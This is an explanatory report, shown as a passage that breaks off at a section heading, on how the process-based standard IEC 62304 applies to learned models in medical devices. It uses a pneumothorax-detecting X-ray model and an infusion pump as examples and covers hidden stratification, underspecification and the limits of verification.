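# Can process-based software safety standards assure learned models in medical devices?

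## What do medical software safety standards require, and why do they judge the process?

Medical device software helps to diagnose, monitor or treat patients, either as part of a machine, such as the program inside an infusion pump, or as a product in its own right, such as an application that looks for disease in X-ray images. In the United States and the European Union, manufacturers usually follow published safety standards, and the main standard for software is process-based. It prescribes how a manufacturer develops and documents software but does not specify how well the software must perform. The manufacturer writes down requirements, designs the software to meet them, reviews the code against the design and tests the result. An assessor then examines the records of that work.

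The approach was developed for software in which programmers wrote every rule. Many newer devices contain a learned model, which is software whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data. By June 2026 the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

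One hypothetical device of this kind is a model that flags a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) on chest X-rays. Its developers collect many thousands of X-rays and label each one "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax". During training, a program runs the model on these images, compares each output with the label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. The weights determine how the finished model responds to an image, and nobody writes them by hand. The developers keep back a separate set of labelled images, the test data, to measure how often the trained model is right. The diagnosis they treat as the truth in both training and testing is called the reference standard, which is unrelated to published safety standards. The manufacturer also has to state the model's intended use, which covers its purpose, the patients it is for and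 who will use it.

### Risk and the safety classes

The central standard for device software is IEC 62304, written by a joint group of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The first edition appeared in 2006, and the text now in force, the IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), merges that edition with an amendment. Before applying the standard, a manufacturer needs risk management under ISO 14971 and a quality management system, usually modeled on ISO 13485, which governs how the whole company handles its procedures and records.

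ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The manufacturer first identifies hazards, which are possible sources of harm, such as a strong painkiller in an infusion pump. It then identifies hazardous situations, in which someone is exposed to a hazard, such as when the pump is connected to a patient and runs ten times too fast. The harm is the injury or damage that may follow, such as the patient stopping breathing. For each sequence from hazard to harm, the manufacturer estimates the probability and severity, compares the result with criteria for acceptable risk, and adds risk controls where the risk is too high. It then evaluates the residual risk and keeps collecting information once the device is in use.

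Manufacturers often split the probability of harm into the chance that the hazardous situation arises and the chance that it then leads to harm. If a pump overdoses in one infusion out of 10,000, and one overdose in 20 causes serious injury, the probability of serious injury is 1/10,000 × 1/20, or 1 in 200,000 per infusion.

For software the first factor is very hard to know. Engineers can measure how often a type of valve fails. A programming mistake causes a failure whenever its triggering conditions come up, and nobody can say how often that will be for a mistake that nobody has found. IEC 62304 sidesteps the difficulty when it comes to deciding how much work a piece of software needs. The manufacturer sets the probability of a software failure at 1 and asks what the worst consequence could be. (Manufacturers tend to overlook that this rule serves only to determine the safety class, as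 the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, points out.) The answer puts the software into one of three classes, which the IEC defines as follows:

- Class A: the software cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or the risk is acceptable once the manufacturer has taken account of risk controls outside the software.
- Class B: the risk is unacceptable even with those outside controls, and the possible harm is an injury that is not serious.
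- Class C: the risk is unacceptable even with those outside controls, and the possible harm is death or serious injury.

Outside controls can be hardware, an independent software system or a health care procedure. The pneumothorax model can contribute to a hazardous situation without touching a patient, because misleading information that leads to the wrong treatment counts. A missed collapsed lung can kill, so the natural class is C. Because a lower class means less work, a manufacturer might still argue for one by counting the radiologist's reading of every image as an outside control.

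That argument would not apply to the FDA, which has its own scheme with two levels of documentation, Basic and Enhanced. According to *What Is IEC 62304?*, a guide from the requirements software vendor Jama Software, the FDA asks for the Enhanced level where a failure could present a probable risk of death or serious injury. It assesses that risk before taking any risk controls into account.

### The steps of the lifecycle

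The class decides which steps a manufacturer must carry out and document. The outline below follows the account by Jama Software.

| Step | What the manufacturer does | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Names the tools, methods and coding rules for the project | A, B, C |
| Requirements | Writes down what the software must do, including its risk controls | A, B, C |
| Architecture | Divides the software into parts and specifies the interfaces between them | B, C |
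| Detailed design | Describes how each smallest part, or unit, works | C, in small part B |
| Unit implementation | Writes the code | A, B, C |
| Unit verification | Checks each unit; at class C also its fault handling, memory use and boundary values | B, C |
| Integration | Joins the units and tests how data and control pass between them | B, C |
| System test | Tests the whole software against its requirements | A, B, C |
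| Release | Identifies the version and records the known defects that remain | A, B, C |
| Maintenance | Evaluates reports from the field and repeats earlier steps for each change | A, B, C |
| Configuration management | Keeps track of every item and version, and allows changes only on an approved request | A, B, C |
| Problem resolution | Investigates each problem, informs those affected and looks for trends | A, B, C |

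Manufacturers choose the order of work, the format of the documents and the people responsible. To decide whether they comply, an assessor inspects the documentation and assesses the activities behind it. The standard sets no maximum error rate, and any performance figures come from the manufacturer's own requirements.

Almost no manufacturer writes all of its own software. An operating system or an open-source library counts as "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP), which means software that was developed for general use and not for the device, or was developed earlier without adequate records. The manufacturer cannot supervise development that has already happened, so its duties are different. For every safety class, it records the component's title, maker and exact version. For classes B and C, it also states what it needs the component to do and on what hardware, checks that the component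 does what is required, and reviews the supplier's published list of defects where a failure could be dangerous. So even IEC 62304 allows components that a manufacturer knows mainly by their behaviour, although the manufacturer cannot declare all of the device's software to be SOUP.

The IEC also excludes validation and the final release of the device from IEC 62304, even when the device consists entirely of software. Validation checks whether the finished device serves its intended use, whereas most of the checks in IEC 62304 are verification, which determines whether software meets its written requirements. The release step in the table covers only a version of the software. For validation, the manufacturer has to use other standards, such as IEC 82304-1 for health software that runs on ordinary computers.

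### Legal standing in the United States and the European Union

American law sorts devices into classes I (low risk) to III (high risk), which are separate from the software classes A to C. The device class largely determines the route to market. In a 510(k) notification, the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. A De Novo request is for a novel device of low or moderate risk. Premarket approval (PMA), for class III devices, requires clinical evidence. The Congressional Research Service reports that most AI-enabled devices so far have been class II and have come through 510(k). The pneumothorax model would probably do the same.

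None of these routes requires a manufacturer to use IEC 62304. The FDA recognises the 2015 text as a consensus standard, and a manufacturer can submit a declaration of conformity to it in place of some documentation on development, maintenance and configuration management. Manufacturers must follow the Quality Management System Regulation, which took effect on 2 February 2026 and incorporates ISO 13485. For all but some of the lowest-risk devices, this includes the ISO rules on design and development, so a manufacturer that does not use IEC 62304 must still keep design records.

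FDA inspectors read these records. In a December 2024 warning letter, the agency told Xoran Technologies that it was unclear whether the company had worked out which tests to repeat after software changes. In 2026 it faulted ZIIP for adding treatments to its app without documentation or supporting verification and validation. Jama Software describes both cases.

EN 62304, the European version of IEC 62304, is not on the list of harmonised standards for the EU's Medical Device Regulation, though accounts differ on whether it is harmonised. Authorities presume that a device which conforms to a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements that standard covers, but only if the European Commission has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal. The list in the Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1182* (2021) had 32 entries as of April 2025, including ISO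 14971 and ISO 13485. Implementing Decisions (EU) 2025/2078, (EU) 2026/193, (EU) 2026/760 and (EU) 2026/1231 then brought the total to 65, by the count in MedTech Europe's *New harmonised standards for Medical Devices and In Vitro Diagnostics Regulations* (2026), without adding EN 62304. A Commission draft of a further amending decision (2026) would add seven more entries, none of which is EN 62304.

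Some of the confusion may come from the directives that the regulation replaced in 2021. The IEC wrote its 2015 amendment partly to help manufacturers who had to show compliance with the standard to meet those directives.

The missing entry probably matters less in practice than in law. Notified bodies, which certify devices for the EU market, expect software documentation to follow EN 62304 and to be more extensive for higher safety classes, according to their association Team-NB, as cited by Jama Software. The Johner Institute also treats the 2015 text as the state of the art, and does not expect the second edition, now in draft, before 2028 or 2029. Manufacturers who depart from the standard can therefore expect to have to explain why, even though following it brings no automatic presumption of conformity.

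### Why the process became the measure

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, is the best-known case of lethal software in medicine. If an operator entered the treatment data quickly and treatment followed at once, the software could release a strong beam without the correct target in place. The resulting injuries included burns and organ damage, and some were fatal, according to Medical Device HQ's *The illustrated guide to medical device software development and IEC 62304*. The fault was in the program, so no part had to wear out or break for it to occur. An operator who typed slowly could have used the machine for a long time without triggering it.

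The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) traces almost all software problems to errors in design and development. Hardware quality also depends on manufacture, and parts degrade with age, but software does not wear out and is trivial to copy. Every copy of a program carries the same errors, so sampling copies is pointless, unlike sampling hardware units from a production line.

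Testing a finished program cannot be relied on to find every error, because there are too many possible inputs. Suppose a pump accepts rates from 0.1 to 999.9 millilitres per hour in steps of 0.1, and volumes from 1 to 9,999 millilitres in steps of 1. That gives 9,999 × 9,999 combinations, or nearly 100 million. Testing them all at one per second would take a little over three years, and adding a third setting with 100 values would extend this to about three centuries. The calculation also leaves out timing, which was critical in the Therac-25 failures. Programs also follow different paths for different inputs, so a defect on a rare path can stay hidden until long after the product is on sale. The FDA concludes that a developer cannot "test quality into" finished code, and that confidence has to come from a mixture of methods applied throughout development, including testing.

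The agency supported this with its own recall data. Of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998, it attributed 242 (7.7%) to software failures. In 192 of those (79%), the defect was introduced by a change made after the product's initial production and distribution. A change that looks small and local can disrupt a distant part of the program, and the person making it may never have met the original developers. IEC 62304 therefore emphasizes maintenance, approved change requests and repeating earlier steps.

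These figures strongly support controlling changes, but they are weaker evidence for the lifecycle as a whole. The FDA counted the causes of recalls and did not compare manufacturers who followed a documented process with those who did not. The data are also from the 1990s, before IEC 62304 existed. Medical Device HQ, which teaches the standard, is uncertain whether it would have prevented all of the Therac-25's problems. The case for judging the process rests mostly on the reasoning about design errors and untestable inputs, which seems sound for software of this type.

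Most of the 2002 guidance is still in effect. The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) replaces only Section 6 of that guidance, which covers software that manufacturers use in production and in their quality systems, and refers makers of device software to the rest. The 2002 guidance cites regulations that the FDA has since rewritten based on ISO 13485, but the agency considers the new requirements substantially similar.

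### One requirement of an infusion pump

An infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. The risk analysis for a new pump might contain the hazardous situation "pump delivers morphine faster than the patient can tolerate". The analysts trace it to the software module where nurses enter the rate. A nurse types 100 instead of 10.0, and the module accepts it. The analysts choose a risk control and write it as a requirement: if the entered rate exceeds the maximum stored for the selected drug, the pump shall not start, and shall display the maximum within one second.

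This is a specification in the full sense, a written statement of required behaviour that is precise enough to determine whether any output is right or wrong. Anyone who knows the drug, its stored maximum and the rate can work out what the pump should do.

In the design document, the engineers place the comparison in the rate-entry module, before the command to the motor. They notice that the requirement does not cover a drug with no stored maximum, and decide that the pump should refuse to start in that case. Every element of the design has to trace back to a requirement, and this refusal does not, so they add one.

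A programmer then writes the code, and a colleague who checks it against the design finds a mistake. The drug table gives the morphine maximum as 10 milligrams per hour, but the code compares that number with a rate in millilitres per hour. The pump behaves correctly with a solution of 1 milligram per millilitre, because the two rates are then numerically equal. With a solution of 2 milligrams per millilitre, it would allow 10 millilitres per hour, or 20 milligrams, which is twice the maximum. A tester who used only the weaker solution would have missed the mistake.

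After the correction, the tester enters rates of 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 millilitres per hour for the weaker solution, and expects the pump to start at the first two and to refuse the third with a message within one second. For the stronger solution, the limit should be 5.0 millilitres per hour. The tester took these expected results from the requirement and wrote them down before the test. The FDA calls the expected result an essential element of a test case, because without it nobody can judge objectively whether the software passed.

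The manufacturer records the links from each hazardous situation to the module, the cause, the requirement, the design, the code and finally the test. This is called traceability. An assessor can follow the links forwards to find any risk control that lacks code or a test, and a reviewer can follow them backwards to find code that no requirement calls for. The greatest benefit may come years later, when someone changes the software. For example, a new developer adding a display in micrograms per minute might change the routine that converts units. The links lead from that routine to the overdose limit, and then to the tests that the developer must repeat. Without them, the developer might not suspect that a change to the display could disable a protection against overdose. Later changes of this sort led to four-fifths of the software recalls in the FDA's count.

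None of these checks tests whether the requirement or the stored maximum is right. If a pharmacist had entered 100 milligrams per hour in the drug table instead of 10, the code would still match the design, every test written from the requirement would still pass, and the records would still be in order. Validation would have to catch the error, when nurses and pharmacists try the finished pump on the kind of prescriptions it is meant for.

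## What is missing when a learned model has no written specification?

The pneumothorax model has no requirement as precise as the infusion pump's overdose limit. In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung partly or completely collapses. The model analyses frontal chest X-rays of adults and flags those that may show a pneumothorax, so that a radiologist reads them sooner. Unflagged X-rays stay in the routine queue, so a radiologist eventually reads every image.

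Devices of this kind are already on the market. CXRDetectAI, which the FDA cleared in July 2026, checks X-rays for pneumothorax and fluid around the lung, then marks them as "critical" or "routine". Its manufacturer lists the software documentation level as Basic, the lower of the FDA's two levels, perhaps because a missed case still gets the reading it would have had without the device. The hypothetical model could therefore belong in class C under IEC 62304 and still need only Basic documentation in the United States.

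### Four kinds of requirement

A manufacturer can try to specify the model's behavior in four ways, which differ in how fully they determine the correct output for a single image.

| Kind of statement | Example for the pneumothorax model | Can anyone write it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Flag suspected pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays of adults, for earlier reading by a radiologist | Yes |
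| Statistical target | Flag at least 95% of X-rays with a pneumothorax and at most 10% of the others | Yes |
| Partial rule | Give the same output if someone rotates the image by two degrees | Yes |
| Complete rule | For any X-ray, determine from the pixels whether the model should flag it | No |

Statistical targets usually concern three measures. Sensitivity is the share of X-rays with a pneumothorax that the model flags, and specificity is the share without one that it does not flag. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the model scores a random X-ray with a pneumothorax higher than a random one without, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. *Utilizing ChatGPT for Curriculum Learning*, a study of one pneumothorax model, aimed for sensitivity and specificity above 0.8 and an AUC of at least 0.95, goals taken from many FDA-cleared devices. The federal regulation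 on triage software, reproduced in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, also calls for separate results by disease stage, imaging equipment and other factors that could distort the overall results. In draft guidance on machine learning, the ISO (2026) recommends that manufacturers set acceptance criteria at the start, so that test results cannot influence them.

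CXRDetectAI missed five of 190 X-rays with a pneumothorax, a sensitivity of 97.4%. Its sensitivity would be the same whether those five showed tiny air pockets that heal by themselves or large ones that could kill. A statistical target applies to a set of images, so no single output can violate it.

Partial rules do apply to single images. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) define several types in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, a study of the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262. An invariant requires the output to stay the same when the input changes in a specified way. If f(x) is the model's output for image x, and g rotates an image by two degrees, the rule is f(g(x)) = f(x) for every x, including X-rays that nobody has taken yet. A necessary condition must hold before the model may give a certain output, for example that the image shows a chest. Neither rule helps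 to decide whether a lung has collapsed, and a model that never flagged anything would satisfy both.

Salay and Czarnecki define a complete rule as one that allows exactly one output for each permitted input. The pump's overdose limit meets this definition for its small task.

### Why nobody can write the complete rule

On a frontal X-ray, a pneumothorax typically appears as a sharp black region along the edge of the lung, without the usual markings of blood vessels, according to *Chest X-ray Pneumothorax Segmentation Using EfficientNet-B4 Transfer Learning in a U-Net Architecture* (2025). A radiologist can use that description, but a programmer would first have to define "edge of the lung" and "blood vessel" in terms of pixel brightness, which is about as hard as defining a pneumothorax that way. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem and give the example of a camera that has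 to recognise pedestrians. An engineer might define a pedestrian as a standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, but each of these parts then needs its own definition, and a person in a wheelchair doesn't fit the description.

The pneumothorax rule would need many exceptions too. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial product, CXR-AID, on emergency and intensive care patients who were lying down, and checked its results against computed tomography (CT). Of the product's 19 false alarms, ten came from folds of skin that looked like the edge of a lung, and four from large air pockets inside diseased lungs. The rule would have to define each of these mimics and any others found later.

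Even with better definitions, an X-ray does not always show whether a patient has the condition. Three board-certified specialists in the same study, reading without AI, found 65.6% of the pneumothoraces that were present on CT. Nakamura and colleagues counted every pneumothorax seen on CT, whereas *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* counted only those that reviewers could also see on the X-ray. The same unflagged image could therefore count as a miss in the first study but not in the second. Whoever chooses the reference standard decides whether the model should flag a pneumothorax that no one can see on the X-ray, often without writing that decision down as a requirement.

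*Evaluating AI Models for Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* comes close to testing whether a description in words is enough. It gave two general-purpose AI models the textbook signs as instructions, along with 2,000 X-rays, half of them with a pneumothorax. One model was right 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The other found 88% of the cases, but only 55% of the X-rays it flagged had one, so it must have flagged about 720 of the 1,000 X-rays without a pneumothorax. This is weak evidence about the instructions, because the models may have been poor at reading X-rays, and newer ones may do much better. But any improvement with the same instructions would come from what the models had learned in training.

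If somebody wrote the complete rule, the manufacturer could program it, then review and test the code like the pump's code. Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, call machine learning arguably inappropriate for safety-related software whose exact behaviour engineers can specify. Developers use machine learning for concepts that are hard to specify, and *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* points out that the lack of a specification then makes safety assessment harder.

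In its summary of another triage device, which the FDA cleared in 2024, the manufacturer VUNO explains that the model learns features from data and that the algorithm is "locked", so the same X-ray always produces the same output. Anyone with the software can therefore find out what it does with a given image. But there is no rule to compare that output with, and VUNO relies on a performance test to verify accuracy.

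### Are the training data the specification?

Banks and Ashmore, of the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, suggest that a learned model's training data take the place of detailed requirements. In aviation, engineers produce these by breaking down each broad requirement until a programmer can turn it into code without ambiguity. Banks and Ashmore therefore argue that reviewers should examine the data as strictly as a requirements document, and they list nine areas to check, including bias, sufficiency and consistency. Their example is a drone that has to detect from its sensors whether it has landed. A very smooth landing on wet ground may produce almost the same readings as flight but be labelled "landing".

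This is good advice about data, but the examples are not a specification in the sense used here. The pump's rule covers every rate a nurse could enter, while 100,000 labelled X-rays specify the answer only for those 100,000 images. Salay and Czarnecki add that nobody can guarantee that a training set is representative, and that the dangerous cases are often the rare ones. Training also does not verify the model, because a model fitted to the examples will tend to agree with them. Banks and Ashmore themselves accept that, with current methods, developers cannot detail a learned model's exact behaviour or assure it through verification.

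Labels can also be wrong. A program extracted the labels in NIH-CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, from radiologists' reports. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports that one image in that collection was entirely grey, and that PadChest, a Spanish collection, included an X-ray of a skull labelled with lung diseases. Written requirements contain errors too, like the wrong maximum in the pump's drug table, but a pharmacist could catch that error by reading one line, while finding wrong labels means reading the X-rays again.

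The most serious gap is the lack of any statement of which features the model may use. Doctors treat many cases of pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Drains are visible on X-rays and mostly occur in patients who have the condition, so a model can score well by looking for drains, although this does not help find untreated patients. Two widely used X-ray collections, NIH-CXR14 (*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, 2026) and CheXpert (*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, 2026), have no annotations for drains, so a developer could not use their labels to enforce a rule against this shortcut.

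### Patients hidden inside one label

The best-known evidence on drains comes from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019). Hidden stratification means that a single label covers distinct groups of cases, so a good average can hide poor results in one group. A radiologist on the research team reviewed the errors of a model trained on NIH-CXR14, noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain, and then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as "drain" or "no drain".

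The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Because 80% of the test cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients who were already being treated and were at much lower risk. The model did worst on the patients for whom an early flag would matter most. A manufacturer that had met a target for overall AUC would have had no reason to check the results for each group.

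Drains were only one example. A model for hip fractures found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays, only 60% of the images with degenerative joint disease were correctly labeled "abnormal". The team also tried to find hidden groups with an algorithm that sorts images into clusters by similarity. This worked rather well for pneumothorax. Drains were present in 17% of cases in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster. On the bone and joint X-rays, the algorithm separated the groups very little.

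Later work confirms the general finding but suggests that the drain problem is less universal. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six newer models that had learned from X-rays, most of them paired with written reports. Five did better on pneumothorax with drains than without, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a score that allows for how rare the condition is. The sixth showed no such gap, but this is weak reassurance because it had done no better than guessing at pneumothorax on another collection. Pedersen and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on top of MedCLIP, one of the five. Its AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than in 2019. However, their drain labels for patients without pneumothorax came from another model, and three of the five images they inspected showed a drain despite being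 labelled as having none.

Chest drains made no visible difference to the sensitivity of the commercial product that Nakamura and colleagues tested. By their counts, it detected 34 of 50 cases with a drain (68%) and 42 of 64 without (66%). With so few patients, the study could easily have missed a real gap of ten percentage points. But the overall sensitivity of 61%, adjusted for patients who appeared more than once, concealed differences by size and location. The product found 97.4% of large pneumothoraces and 44.9% of small ones, and 69.5% of those in the upper part of the lung and 37.5% of those in the lower part. The difference by size is fairly reassuring, because doctors can often leave a small pneumothorax without a drain. The researchers could establish that difference only because they measured the air on CT.

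Manufacturers can report subgroup results only for groups that someone has recorded. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that clinically relevant failures do not always correspond to the patient data developers have. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) raises the same concern about properties of the image signal that clinical records do not include. Requirements for subgroup results, such as those in the triage regulation, therefore help only with known groups.

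### Different models that pass the same test

Drains mislead a model because they predict the label in the training data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a problem that can arise even without such a misleading feature. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on test data from the same source as the training data but behave differently elsewhere. The procedure then returns one of these models more or less arbitrarily.

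Their experiments varied the random seed, which determines the random choices in training, such as the starting values of some of the weights. In one experiment, they trained ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina due to diabetes, using identical code, data and settings but different seeds. The ten models did about equally well on the standard test of 3,712 images. On 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data, their AUCs varied significantly more than on the standard test (p = 0.007). Two of the models predicted almost equally reliable probabilities for each of the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their predictions clearly differed for the fifth.

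A second experiment, with ten models for skin conditions, gave weaker results. The models differed more in accuracy on some skin types than they did overall, but sampling noise could explain most of this. Only skin type IV, on a scale from light to dark, stood out (p = 0.03). The team calls this finding exploratory. They tested four skin types, and chance alone would produce at least one result that extreme about one time in nine.

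More recent studies suggest that the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and data. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, collected medical imaging results in which changing the seed typically moved scores by 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points. In their simulations, with a variation of one point, two models had to differ by more than three points for confidence that one was better. Their figures come from test sets of fewer than 200 cases, and they expect the overall variation to shrink in larger ones, though perhaps not within subgroups. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) reports retraining four chest X-ray models with three further seeds each. Two hardly changed, one varied slightly, and the fourth dropped from an average AUC of 0.616 to 0.579. Stable averages do not rule out differences on an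 unfamiliar camera, where D'Amour and colleagues found them.

Even moderate variation is awkward for a process-based standard. If the manufacturer of the pneumothorax model recorded its code, data, settings and seed, anyone could reproduce the model exactly. But if ten seeds give ten models that all meet the written requirements, those requirements give no reason to sell one rather than any of the other nine.

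### Deliberately altered images

An attacker who knows a model's weights can calculate a change to an X-ray that switches the model's output but is too faint for a radiologist to notice. Banks and Ashmore warn about inputs for which a small shift causes a large change in output, and about data poisoning, in which an attacker alters a small fraction of the training data. The ISO's draft guidance lists cybersecurity among the risks manufacturers must manage. Yet an ordinary requirements document for the pneumothorax model would not mention faint patterns of pixels, since they mean nothing to a doctor. The pump's overdose check has no similar weakness because it only compares two numbers.

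A manufacturer could write a partial rule that the output must stay the same if no pixel changes by more than one grey level, but no useful model can satisfy this rule for all images. A long series of such changes could turn an X-ray with a large pneumothorax into a normal one, and if no step may change the output, the first and last images must get the same answer. The manufacturer would have to limit the rule to images that clearly do or do not show a pneumothorax, but deciding which images those are requires the definition that nobody could write. Testing every allowed change is also infeasible. If each pixel in a 1,024 by 1,024 image may go up one level, go down one level or stay the same, the number of variants has about 500,000 digits.

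Image alterations can also reduce accuracy when no attacker is involved. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 models to classify everyday photographs, varying only the random seed. On normal photographs, average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated ones, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, so accuracy on normal photographs gave little indication of which models would be more accurate on pixelated ones.

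### What partial rules can recover

Salay and Czarnecki estimate that the absence of a specification rules out about half of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends them. They still see uses for a partial specification, which can guide the choice of training data and model type, constrain training, and provide a basis for tests and for checks during use. For the pneumothorax model, a conventional program could read the body part from the image file's header and reject an image of a skull. Because that program follows a complete rule, IEC 62304 applies to it without difficulty.

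D'Amour and colleagues similarly recommend stress tests based on "contracts", which are explicit statements of expected behaviour that a test can refute. The manufacturer could require similar accuracy with and without drains, a minimum accuracy on X-rays from a hospital that supplied no training data, and stable outputs when an image is rotated. It could then train ten models and choose one that passes all three tests. The team's results suggest that this need not reduce accuracy on ordinary test data. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) extends this approach by altering test images to simulate a different scanner or patient group, and compares the results with those on real images from that group.

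Combining the two kinds of requirement closes some loopholes. The model that never flags anything satisfies the rotation rule but fails any sensitivity target, and a model that relies on drains may reach the overall target but fail a separate one for patients without them. Together, the requirements are probably the best available substitute for a specification, but they have two limits. First, somebody has to think of each rule, and the rule about drains became obvious only after a radiologist had examined a model's mistakes. Second, some important changes have no simple formula. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, the odds that the product would detect a pneumothorax were about a sixth as high when the patient's body was turned relative to the X-ray beam. Rotating the image file can't reproduce that change, so testing it requires X-rays of patients who were actually turned.

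### Vague requirements in conventional software

Conventional software rarely has an ideal specification, so it would be unfair to compare learned models with that ideal. Alexander (2018) observed in a mailing-list message, *AI and safety*, that the gap between what engineers specify and what they really want also exists outside machine learning, and even outside software. Much clinical software starts from vague requirements. For example, a hospital might ask for a monitor that alerts nurses when a patient "deteriorates", and doctors could disagree about what that means as much as radiologists do about a doubtful X-ray.

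With the monitor, however, someone has to define deterioration before a programmer can write the code. The team might choose a heart rate above 120 for 30 seconds. Verification would not reveal whether this is a poor definition, but the rule is documented, so a nurse can object to it and a tester can check the code against it. For the pneumothorax model, training settles the doubtful cases, and the decision exists only in the weights. The objection is therefore strongest against the idea that conventional software is sure to serve its purpose, which validation has to establish for both kinds of product. It is much weaker for verification, because the monitor's team has a definite rule to check against, while the pneumothorax model's team has only targets and partial rules.

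## Which steps of the software lifecycle standard still work on a learned model?

IEC 62304 makes no exception for learned models, so a team that has only targets and partial rules for its model must still carry out every step. Some steps work as well as they did for the infusion pump, but others produce complete records that prove very little. How well a step works depends mainly on which part of the product the team applies it to.

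### The surrounding code, the training code and the weights

Much of the pneumothorax device is ordinary code. A program opens the image file, checks that it holds a frontal chest X-ray, shrinks the image to the size the model accepts, and passes it on. The model returns a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, say 0.5, the program moves the X-ray up the radiologist's list.

All of this code can have a full specification. For example, some X-ray machines store images with the greys reversed, so air appears white instead of black. A requirement can state that the program shall turn such images back before the model receives them, and a tester can check the result pixel by pixel. A mistake here could make the model miss most collapsed lungs in images from one type of machine, so the standard is as useful for this code as it was for the pump.

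The training code is a separate program that prepares the labelled images, adjusts the weights and measures the results. It usually stays on the manufacturer's computers. IEC 62304 covers software that is a medical device or part of one. The training code is neither, so it falls outside the standard's scope, as NSF's *Challenges at the Intersection of Medical Device Software and Machine Learning* points out. (NSF is a certifier that also sells advice to device makers.) Yet faults in the training code can affect patients. If it puts X-rays of the same patient into both the training and the test data, the test result may look better than it should. If it adjusts brightness differently from the code in the device, the images the model receives in use will differ from those it was trained on.

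Manufacturers must also validate the tools they use to develop software. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021), a survey of the rules, includes libraries for labelling data, preparing data and training models among these tools. But a team can validate a tool by showing that it works as intended, which is usually much less work than designing, reviewing and tracing every unit of it.

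The weights are a file of numbers, often millions of them. A team can store the file, give it a version number and calculate a short fingerprint from its contents that changes if anyone alters a digit. Reviewing the file is much harder because the numbers have no names or comments. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) used a language model to interpret small image classifiers from their weights. Its report on a network that tells cats from dogs traced the evidence through only 7 of the 77 channels in one layer. In another network, it linked a feature for green to output 4 and labeled that output "frog", on the assumption that the network was trained on animal photographs. The network actually sorted satellite images, and output 4 meant trees.

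This evidence is indirect, since it relies partly on the language model's own reports, and no session required calculating a network's output. Better tools may improve on these results. But a reviewer of the pneumothorax model would probably have to examine a much larger network, and would have to judge whether the weights are right as well as what they do.

### The clauses applied to the weights

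The surrounding code needs no special treatment, so the table below covers only the weights.

| Clause | Assumption behind it | What the team can still do | What a good result no longer proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 Requirements | Requirements determine the correct output | State permitted images, performance targets and partial rules | That the output for any one X-ray is right |
| 5.3 Architecture | Engineers can divide software into parts with separate tasks | Treat the model as one part with a fixed input and output | That anyone knows what happens inside that part |
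| 5.4 Detailed design | A programmer can write each unit from its design | Record the type and size of the network and the training settings | That the design determines the behaviour |
| 5.5 Unit implementation and verification | Faults are in code that people can read and test | Check the code that runs the network | That the weights are any good |
| 5.6 Integration | Parts that work alone may fail together | Compare the model's scores before and after installation | That the scores were right in the first place |
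| 5.7 System test | Each test has an expected result | Measure error rates on labelled X-rays | That the model does as well on other kinds of X-ray |
| 6 Maintenance | Engineers can tell what a change affects | Repeat every test after retraining | That outputs outside the test data are still right |
| 7 Risk management | Analysts can trace a hazardous situation to a cause in the software | Add and verify controls outside the model | That a control applied through the training data works in each case |
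| 8 Configuration management | A version number identifies exactly what is in use | Record versions of weights, data and code | Almost nothing is lost |
| 9 Problem resolution | A wrong output comes from a fault that someone can correct | Collect similar cases, retrain and look for trends | That the correction did no damage elsewhere |

### From the requirements to the system test

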